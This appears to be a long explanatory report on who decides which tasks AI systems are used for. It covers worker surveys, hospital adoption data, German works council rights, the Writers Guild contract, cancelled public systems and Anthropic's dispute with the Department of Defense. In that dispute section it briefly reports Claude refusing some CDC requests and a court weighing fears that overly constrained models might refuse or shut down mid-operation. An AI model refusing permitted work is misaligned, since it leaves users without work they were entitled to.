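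The way the companies sort the conversations is also biased. Anthropic matches them to tasks in the same Labor Department database of occupations that OpenAI used for GDPval. If a carer asks Claude to organize a parent's medicines, the system has to match the request to a paid worker's task, so the use is counted but the data may not show that the care was unpaid.

Personal use of AI is weak evidence of what organizations use it for, since they may spend their AI budgets on something else. Millions of patients' questions about pain could reveal a need that no investor has funded, but the developer holds those records and hospitals don't see them. If no product addresses a need and users haven't asked an AI about it, researchers have to ask people directly. For example, they can survey workers about which tasks they want AI to do and compare the answers with what start-ups are building.

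## Workplace surveys and bargaining over the tasks given to AI

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in the United States in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. They asked workers which parts of their jobs they wanted AI agents to take over. AI agents are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks using ordinary software. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from the same Labor Department database that OpenAI used for GDPval. The researchers recruited the workers through LinkedIn, Prolific and Upwork.

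Each participant began with a short spoken interview about their work. Before rating a task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They rated, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how far current systems could do each task.

Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, but for just 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers' ratings correlated weakly (0.17) with the experts' ratings of what AI could do.

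Shao and colleagues then used an AI model to match these tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in start-ups. They report that 41.0% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. But the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted automated and the others, so start-ups seem to have neither sought out nor avoided the tasks workers wanted to hand over. The imbalance between occupations is clearer, because the five with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis.

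The study has several limits. Y Combinator is only one investor, and the matching relied on short company profiles. Some workers may have hidden their views because they feared for their jobs. The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and AI can now probably do many of the tasks they considered too hard. More importantly for the choice of problems, participants could only rate tasks from a list of existing work. A nurse could ask for help with keeping records, but not with looking for untreated pain if nobody currently does that. The spoken interviews gave workers more room to propose their own uses. One participant wanted an agent to check quality reports on genetic sequencing data and flag problem samples.

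### Who picks the tasks inside companies

An idea like this competes with AI that arrives in other ways. Executives may order staff to use it, a department manager may start a project, a software supplier may add it to an existing product, or employees may use tools that nobody approved. Large surveys mostly record whether companies use AI and for what, so they rarely distinguish these routes.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, so an executive who orders staff to adopt AI may have little experience of using it. Executives also expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to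 raise employment by 0.5%. Employees asked to suggest tasks for AI may not realize that their managers expect job cuts.

The purposes for which companies report using AI are indirect evidence of departments' influence. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) summarizes a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which found that 20% of firms, and 52% of those with at least 250 employees, used AI. Marketing and sales was the most common purpose, and business administration, finance and IT security were also among the top four. Each of these functions usually has its own manager, and sales and finance managers can easily express results in money. But the same purposes could also top the list if a chief executive ordered everyone to use AI to increase sales.

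Small firms mostly take what suppliers offer. An OECD (2026) survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized businesses found that most used off-the-shelf AI products, although the sample was not representative.

Unapproved use is the hardest to count. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), a European Central Bank survey found that 52% of workers used AI on the job in 2026. The gap between this figure and the 20% of firms does not measure secret use, because large firms employ many of the workers, the two surveys cover different countries, and a manager may not count a chatbot as company AI. To measure secret use, a survey would have to ask workers whether their employer knew, and some would have good reason not to answer honestly.

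### Hospitals and the companies that supply their records software

The evidence is better for tools bundled with other software, because the national survey of US hospitals includes a question about who developed their AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and found that 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text. The table shows where hospitals that used each type got it. Many named more than one source.

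| Source of the AI | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the hospital's records software | 74% | 61% |
| Another company | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

The records vendors' share for predictive AI was 80% in the 2024 survey, but that figure covered only hospitals whose predictive AI was built into their records software. The 2025 figure also includes hospitals that used only separate tools, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the vendors' influence has declined.

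Where hospitals get their AI depends heavily on the task. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got it only from their records vendor, while 73% of those that used AI to help interpret medical images got it only from other sources. Records vendors have an advantage in message drafting because it is easiest inside the software where staff already read and send messages.

Hospitals that used their records vendor's models reported 2.48 more uses of AI, out of a possible 16, than hospitals that did not, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics. Richwine and colleagues suggest that vendors may encourage more uses by exposing staff to AI. But some of the difference could arise even if vendors had no influence on the number of uses, because a hospital with more uses has more chances to include a vendor model. If each use had a 40% chance of coming from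 the records vendor, a hospital with two uses would have a 64% chance of having at least one vendor model, and a hospital with ten uses would have a chance of over 99%.

A comparison of vendors is more convincing, because hospitals usually choose records software for reasons other than AI, and often chose it years ago. Hospitals that used software from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than hospitals with other vendors. Epic's customers may still differ from other hospitals in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

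In 2024, 32% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records software and another 25% planned to have it within a year, for an expected total of 57%. The survey question that year covered only these built-in tools, as Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) explain in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, which is close to the plan. Richwine and colleagues conclude that hospitals far exceeded their plans, but they use a 2025 figure of 77%, which also includes separate tools. Hospitals seem to have adopted built-in tools roughly as expected, while also using many separate ones.

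None of this shows who inside a hospital proposed a use. Hospitals that belonged to a larger group were 43 percentage points more likely to use predictive models of their own, perhaps because a central team builds them for every hospital in the group. In that case, the nurses might have to persuade people in another city to support their pain project. The survey has a box for other clinical uses, where a hospital could write in a pain model. However, the person who knows most about the hospital's IT is supposed to fill in the survey, and may not know what a nurse asks a chatbot on the ward.

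### What German works councils can demand

In Germany, employees can influence these choices through a works council, a body they elect to represent them to their employer. Employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, though many never do. Its rights come from the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), available in English on the government site Gesetze im Internet. The law firm Freshfields notes that the act mentions artificial intelligence in three places without defining it.

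Under section 90, an employer that plans to use AI must inform the works council in good time. The two sides must then discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's suggestions and objections to influence the plan. This gives employees an earlier say than the frontline workers in American public agencies had, but the employer can still go ahead over the council's objections.

Section 80 helps the council understand the plan. Since a 2021 reform, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* explains that the council must still reach an agreement with the employer about the expert, but the employer can no longer argue that none is needed. An expert could, for example, help a council find out that a model predicts cost rather than illness.

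The strongest right covers technology that monitors employees. Section 87 requires the works council's agreement before an employer introduces it, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. According to a guide from the CHRO Association, an organization of human resources chiefs, this right covers any system "capable of monitoring" employees' behaviour or performance. It therefore applies to a lot of ordinary software, including a billing tool that logs who entered each code. Covington (2026), another law firm, advises employers to expect section 87 to be central to many AI projects.

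This right helps works councils block systems more than propose them. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 1989 that a works council could not use it to demand a monitoring system, because its purpose is to protect employees from such systems. A council can use it to negotiate which data about staff a system records and what managers may do with that data, but not to make a hospital use AI for treating pain rather than for billing.

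The right also doesn't apply when the employer can't see what employees do. Rödl & Partner's *AI systems in the employment relationship* describes a company that let staff use ChatGPT through a browser with their private accounts. The works council asked the Hamburg labour court to make the company forbid this. The court refused in January 2024, partly because the employer had no access to the data in those accounts. When employees choose their own AI tasks this way, their works council may have less control than if the company had bought a system for everyone.

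Two lesser-known sections come closer to letting the works council set the agenda. Section 95 requires the council's consent to guidelines for selecting people in hiring, transfers and dismissals, including guidelines drawn up with AI. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can demand such guidelines and negotiate the criteria, so it can help define what a hiring model should select for.

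Section 92a lets a works council propose ways to protect or promote employment, including new working methods and investments. The employer must discuss the proposal and explain any rejection, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees. The council could suggest an AI tool for finding untreated pain if it could argue that the tool would benefit employment. The hospital could still refuse, but its refusal would be a recorded decision rather than a nondecision.

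Even a well-advised works council usually negotiates over a product that a vendor has already designed. Klengel (2026) argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that councils do their best to limit the risks of AI but will eventually need standards that apply beyond a single company. Klengel directs a labour law institute at a foundation linked to German trade unions.

### A Hollywood contract

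American workers have no works councils, and only about one in ten belongs to a union. Union members can bargain for limits on AI in their contracts. The best-known example is the agreement that the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, reached with the studios in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months.

Under the agreement, a studio could not require a writer to use AI writing software. It had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI. AI output did not count as literary material or source material, so a studio could not hand a writer an AI draft and pay the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio consented. The studios also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their use of generative AI.

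The agreement removed some of the savings from generating scripts but did not ban studios from doing so. A rule about pay can therefore affect which uses of AI an employer considers, even though the employer remains free to propose them. The agreement did not cover most uses outside writing, such as predicting which films will sell. The table compares it with the German rights.

| Right | Propose a use | Define its target | Block it |
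|---|---|---|---|
| Early information and discussion (section 90) | Suggest changes to the employer's plan | Advise | No |
| Outside expert (section 80) | No | Get help in questioning it | No |
| Monitoring technology (section 87) | Generally no | Negotiate what the system records about staff | Yes, unless the conciliation committee allows it |
| Selection guidelines (section 95) | Demand guidelines in larger workplaces, but not an AI system | Negotiate the criteria | Yes, for the guidelines, unless the committee allows them |
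| Employment proposals (section 92a) | Yes, and the employer must respond | Suggest one | No |
| Writers' agreement of 2023 | Ask to use AI in their own work | No | Refuse to use AI, but not stop the studio from using it |

### Whether consultation changes the outcome

The OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries in early 2022. *The impact of AI on the workplace* reported that consulting workers was associated with better outcomes for them. According to Statista's summary of the figures, 60% of the finance employers that consulted workers or their representatives, and 65% of those in manufacturing, said this had led to at least one result, such as new guidelines or changes to the company's AI strategy. Over a third in each sector said it had led to a collective agreement.

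These are employers' own accounts, and a new guideline may not change which tasks AI is given. The consultations most often covered skills and training, and least often covered possible job losses and effects on wages. Shao and colleagues asked every worker to think about job loss before rating a task, so many of these consultations may have left out a concern that affects which tasks workers want to give up.

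A bigger difficulty is that better-run firms may consult their workers more. Suppose there are 100 well-run firms and 100 badly run ones, all the same size, and consultation has no effect. In well-run firms, 70% of workers say AI has improved their jobs, and in badly run firms 40% do. If 80 of the well-run firms consult and only 20 of the badly run ones do, 64% of workers in the consulting firms will report an improvement, compared with 46% in the others. A survey would show an 18-point gap even though consultation caused none of it. The same problem affects European data cited by Sandrine Cazes of the OECD, in which firms that used AI had better working conditions if they had some form of worker representation.

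Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (2026) reports on a study of 252 listed German companies from 2010 to 2020 by researchers at the universities of Marburg and Göttingen. Of these companies, 111 had employee representatives on their supervisory boards. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers matched all 252 with companies elsewhere in Europe that had no such representatives but were similar in size, industry and range of businesses. The companies with employee representatives scored significantly higher on a measure of digital transformation.

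Matching accounts for the obvious differences, but not for every difference between Germany and its neighbours. The measure combined digital patents, digital sales, digital skills and whether the company had a chief digital officer, so it reflects how much companies digitalized, not which problems they chose. Board seats also differ from works councils, and a foundation linked to trade unions paid for the research. Still, the result counts against the idea that giving employees formal power generally holds back new technology.

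*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an experiment on consultation at three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated system for managing work. The researchers could change the system's design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the participants were discussing the design of a system that someone else had already chosen.

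Better evidence may come soon. The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, although *The employment impact of AI*, a brief based on them, is about jobs, not consultation. A stronger test would compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold for employee rights, much as the Oregon studies used rules that school officials had not chosen.

### The employers' case

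Employers' main worry about early bargaining is delay. Suppose a hospital wants software that writes doctors' notes and saves each of 200 doctors half an hour a day. If negotiations take six months, or about 125 working days, the hospital loses 12,500 hours of doctors' time. The product may also be out of date by the time everyone agrees. Managers have to answer to the hospital's owners for the results, while a works council that blocks a useful system does not. German employers and unions were still divided over this in December 2026, when they agreed a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of employees' rights, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

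The argument about delay is strong when the tool works as promised. But in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. A few months' delay would so far have made little difference to the average firm. It may matter more as AI improves, and the executives expected a 1.4% gain in productivity over the next three years.

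AI use can sometimes begin before bargaining. IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union, has about 2,500 employees of its own. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how they tried out AI together within agreed limits, then used these trials as the basis for binding agreements that allow more uses and rule out others. A union is an unusually sympathetic employer, so other employers may find this harder. A trial also has to leave the old way of working intact, unlike the benefits office's free pilot.

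The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what managers are held responsible for. A finance director whose bonus depends on revenue is responsible for unpaid bills but perhaps not for untreated pain. Nurses on a works council might correct for this, since they see the patients. But the council represents employees, whose interests can conflict with patients' interests. A model that finds untreated pain would show which nurses had missed it, so the council could use its rights over monitoring to delay a project that some of the nurses had wanted.

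## Case studies of AI uses that were refused or stopped

Much of what researchers know about blocking power comes from AI systems that people stopped. These conflicts tend to leave good records because opponents write letters, talk to reporters and go to court. But like audits and registers, most of these records begin after an organization has already chosen a system.

### Cancelled and abandoned systems

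Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, studied automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) put the number at 61, across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Automating Public Services*, the researchers used desk research, documents and interviews, and examined cases in fraud detection, policing and child welfare more closely.

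Whittaker and Taylor, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, say the systems were cancelled mainly because they had missed their goals, done serious harm, or met strong opposition from communities, journalists or people who sued. These reasons overlap, and they don't show how often the deciding objection was to a system's purpose rather than its performance.

One way to separate objections to a system's errors from objections to its purpose is to ask whether the objectors would accept a version that made no mistakes. Suppose a city cancels a model for finding benefit overpayments after it wrongly accuses hundreds of families. If the families object only to the false accusations, the vendor can return with a more accurate model, but that won't satisfy them if they think the city should be looking for unclaimed benefits instead. A report that "public opposition" ended the system could describe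 either objection.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana, 2024) examines 40 cases of "algorithm abandonment", in which an organization stops designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms rather than just its cost. It finds that campaigns against an algorithm go through six phases, sometimes more than once: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Outsiders may therefore have to find, explain and publicize a problem before the organization decides anything, and none of the phases covers choosing what to do instead.

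Newer records cover more systems in less detail. The US federal inventory lists retired uses without giving reasons, so a model that residents opposed for years would look the same as one that an agency replaced with a cheaper product. Interviews and audits explain a few cases. The Department of Veterans Affairs' model for finding suicidal thinking was ended because it performed poorly, while the director who stopped a finished child welfare model may well have objected to its purpose.

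### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) use Claude for two purposes. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts.

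American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the Department used Claude.

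In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing the use of Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

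Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would cut it off from other agencies and from companies that worked with the Department, and designate it a supply chain risk, a label that allows the Department to exclude a supplier. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

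Amodei refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each prohibition. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he wrote that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help research ways to make them reliable.

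Amodei might therefore accept the use of a model that made no mistakes in weapons, at least with proper oversight. But such a model would make mass surveillance easier, so only his objection to surveillance is clearly about the purpose.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal post that soon leaked. He then apologized for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

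Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, which described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and the Department told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

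Hegseth's ultimatum resembles the take-it-or-leave-it offer in the setter model, except that he could also increase the penalty for refusing. At first Anthropic risked losing an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut this. Anthropic refused anyway, and told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company. A smaller vendor that got most of its income from the Department would probably have signed.

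### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged him in two courts on 9 March. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But she wrote that the Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

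The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

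The evidence in the San Francisco case gives this warning only limited support. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Department's systems, and the Department tests each new model before approving it. Training could still make a model refuse an unusual request. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. That is true of every large language model, and the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

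On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, but the request was still pending in late November. Unless the full court decides otherwise, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems. It is less clear whether Anthropic still has its contracts. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Department cancelled them, but the government argued in San Francisco that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

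Other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology during the same months. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### The arguments over who should choose the uses

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president, whose appointees run the armed forces under laws that Congress passes, while nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could exclude the uses it disliked, what the military could do would depend partly on the beliefs of whichever company had the best model. There is also a practical concern, because Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would work poorly during an attack.

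Anthropic argues that a supplier knows what its product can safely do and may decline to sell it for some purposes. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Department and that it could choose a contractor closer to its own views. Claiming a right to refuse is more modest than seeking "veto power" over military operations, which is what Hegseth accused him of.

The comparison holds only while there are other suppliers. If one company had the only model good enough for a task, or if all the leading companies refused together, the terms of service would work much like a law nobody had voted on. In February 2026 the Department had several suppliers to choose from, so the democratic argument against Anthropic's refusal was fairly weak. It would be stronger against an agreement among all the suppliers to refuse the same uses.

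The meaning of "any lawful use" is also less settled than it sounds. The Department's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what is lawful, and Amodei argued that some mass surveillance using purchased data may be legal only because Congress has not dealt with it. Congress could settle the question by passing a law on either use, which would be better than leaving it to a contract negotiation.

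It is also unclear whether the Department wanted to do either thing. A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two prohibitions would have barred little that the Department wanted to do, and the dispute was mostly over who could rule out a use in advance.

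It seems reasonable for a government to look for another supplier and for a supplier to turn down a customer. The designation is harder to defend because it went beyond ending a purchase. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier that expects such punishment has much less power to block a use than its contract suggests.

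### Licence plate cameras in Austin

Residents can sometimes stop a system without going to court. Police in Austin, Texas, had been testing Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read licence plates and recognize vehicles. When the contract came up for renewal in 2025, residents and civil liberties groups objected, largely because they feared that federal immigration agents would get the data. Several council members also had doubts. In June the city's managers withdrew the renewal from the council's agenda before a vote, and the programme ended that month.

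The council did not vote, so a researcher who counted its decisions, as Dahl did in New Haven, would miss this case. The objectors won by keeping the proposal from reaching a vote, a tactic that officials usually use against objectors.

After the objectors succeeded, the police could still ask for a different company's cameras, or for the same cameras with stricter rules on sharing data. The objectors would then have to organize again.

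### What a refusal can achieve

Anthropic was in a similar position after its refusal. It had kept its own model out of two uses, but it had no say in what the Department did with OpenAI's. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the supporters who filed briefs in Anthropic's lawsuit included civil liberties groups, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. But the judges were deciding whether Hegseth could lawfully exclude a supplier, so none of these people could ask the court to choose a better use for military AI.

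Someone who can only block AI projects can at most keep or restore the status quo. How much this helps depends on what they want. A resident who wants no cameras gets what they want when the cameras come down. A charity that wants a city to find unclaimed benefits gains much less by stopping a model that detects overpayments, since families still go without the money. If the city then proposes a model to spot false addresses, the charity can block that too and still be no closer to the project it wanted.

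Blocking a project can lead to more than this if the other side expects it to happen again. A benefits office that has lost two projects to protests might ask the charity for its views before planning a third. Anticipated reactions would then help the weaker side, though the office would still decide whom to ask and what to do with the answers. *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, a University of Southampton post about the Data Justice Lab's review, reports the researchers' complaint that affected people lack opportunities to decide democratically whether governments should use such systems at all.

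### Conflicts that nobody sees

Case studies also give a misleading idea of how often refusals succeed. Suppose people object to 100 planned uses of AI. In 70 cases, the objector fails to persuade a manager and gives up. In 20, the organization quietly drops the plan. The other ten become public disputes, and the organization drops the plan in six of them. Objectors have therefore succeeded in 26% of cases. A researcher who studies the public disputes will find a success rate of 60%, and one who collects reports of cancelled systems will find six cases, all successes.

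Johnson and colleagues studied 40 abandoned algorithms. Because their sample includes only abandoned systems, it can't show what share of campaigns to stop such systems fail, but it can show how successful campaigns work. Cases that never became public are harder to study, for much the same reason Polsby doubted that anyone could study nondecisions.

In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised the company's concerns. They may have agreed with him or never thought about the two uses. Or they may have shared the concerns but kept quiet because they thought they would lose the contract if they objected, as the school administrators in Springdale kept quiet about their grievances. Outsiders can't tell which, and the designation gave vendors with doubts even more reason not to mention them.

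If Amodei had given in on 26 February, there would probably have been no lawsuit, and the emails in which he and Michael argued over the two uses might never have become public. A researcher would have found only a signed contract allowing all lawful uses. Researchers would need earlier drafts of other vendors' contracts to learn whether those vendors once asked for limits.

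## Studies of public participation and council approval

Residents of Austin got rid of the licence plate cameras only after the police had started using them. Supporters of public participation want people to have a say earlier, while an organization can still change a project or drop it. Researchers have studied how much influence participants have in practice, and some American cities legally require their councils' approval to buy surveillance technology.

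### How much participants get to decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 research articles about AI systems designed with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the articles' authors. They distinguished four levels of participation. Designers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussions of existing options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the project, which means participants also decide how the process works.

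Most projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, for example how the system explained its results. Eight gave them a say in the model, such as its objective or decision threshold, and eight (not necessarily the same ones) involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out using AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 involved people only once.

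No project let participants rule out AI, which is not very surprising because the researchers searched for articles describing the design of an AI system. They would probably have missed a project in which residents rejected AI at the first meeting. The interviews are better evidence on this point. Authors in companies, universities and government said their organizations often let them discuss how to deploy AI, but not whether to. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

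A later review, *Co-Producing AI* (2025), also found that organizers often consult people during a single phase and leave experts to define the problem. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Of the 131 participatory projects it collected from around the world, 85 (65%) involved people in formulating the problem, 16 in training a model, and nine in developing one.

But Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, and excluded ordinary user testing. This rule would remove many of the projects that Delgado and colleagues counted. A project could qualify if people helped formulate the problem, even if they could not reject AI. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census, and the searches were mainly in English and German. The two studies therefore don't show that participants gained power between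 2023 and 2026. They do suggest that early participation is possible, and that it may be a small part of what designers call participation.

### Records from Allegheny County and Detroit

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public participation often changes little partly because of how agencies record it. An agency counts meetings, lists who attended, and sorts comments into categories it chose beforehand. A comment about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to deploy the system does not. They say such a demand either disappears from the record or becomes one more preference for officials to weigh. They call this the "legibility trap", drawing on James Scott's work on how states simplify societies to administer them.

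They tested the idea on 22 documents: eight from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, seven from Detroit and seven from Oakland, California. For each document they recorded five things:

- whose voice appeared in it
- which words described the public's contribution
- how officials justified the decision
- where in the document the public appeared
- what community members had said elsewhere that the document left out

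Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their disagreements by discussion.

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a child welfare model that scores a family's risk when somebody calls the county's hotline to report possible maltreatment. The county had sought "decision support tools" in 2014, and Pandey and Saxena argue that this purchase settled the main question before any public engagement began. Their argument relies mostly on later documents rather than the 2014 request itself.

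In one of the documents, a list of questions and answers, the county calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project, three of them early on. According to an evaluation, the people consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions participation by the families whose records the model uses. At community meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already had, rather than collecting new data.

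An outside ethics review found "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". It didn't address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child, an objection that affected families raised in separate research published in 2019. As with the algorithm that predicted patients' costs, testing the tool's accuracy could not resolve an objection to what it was designed to predict.

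The Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. They added the technology to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Civil rights groups organized against it, and in September 2020 the council voted on whether to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, an activist, told the council that the city had used the technology "against Black residents" although it was racially biased and mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate said that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena think the debate reduced a charge of racial injustice to a preference that could be outweighed.

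The 2020 vote was a decision rather than a nondecision, because the opponents made their case and lost. The 2017 purchase comes closer to a nondecision, but the earliest community document in the study dates from 2019, and people can hardly object to a contract they have not heard about. The delay also changed the effect of a refusal. In 2017, refusing would have left the police as they were, but by 2020 it would have taken away a tool they were already using. The purchase had therefore moved the status quo point, much as the benefits office's free pilot did.

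### How Oakland's ordinance works

Oakland's rules grew out of a campaign against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port. CityLab (2019) reported that emails revealed the project's real purpose was to spy on protesters, and that the city reduced its scope. A temporary committee wrote rules for the centre and suggested a permanent body, so in 2016 the city created the Privacy Advisory Commission, made up of civilian volunteers. A surveillance ordinance followed in 2018. The table shows the main steps as amended by Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

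| Stage | What city staff must do | What reviewers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeking money or bids | Notify the commission's chair and explain the need at its next meeting | Commission can support the plan, object, suggest changes or take no action |
| Before going to the council | Submit an impact report and a policy on permitted uses | Commission has 90 days to recommend adopting, changing or rejecting the policy |
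| Council vote | Present any changes the commission proposed | Council can approve or refuse |
| Every year after approval | Report on uses, data sharing, complaints, breaches and costs | Council can review the report |

Staff must first notify the commission unusually early, before they apply for a grant and possibly before they have chosen a vendor. The impact report must later describe the alternatives they considered, including ones without new technology, and explain why each is inadequate. But as with the British register, the report doesn't have to include alternatives that staff never considered.

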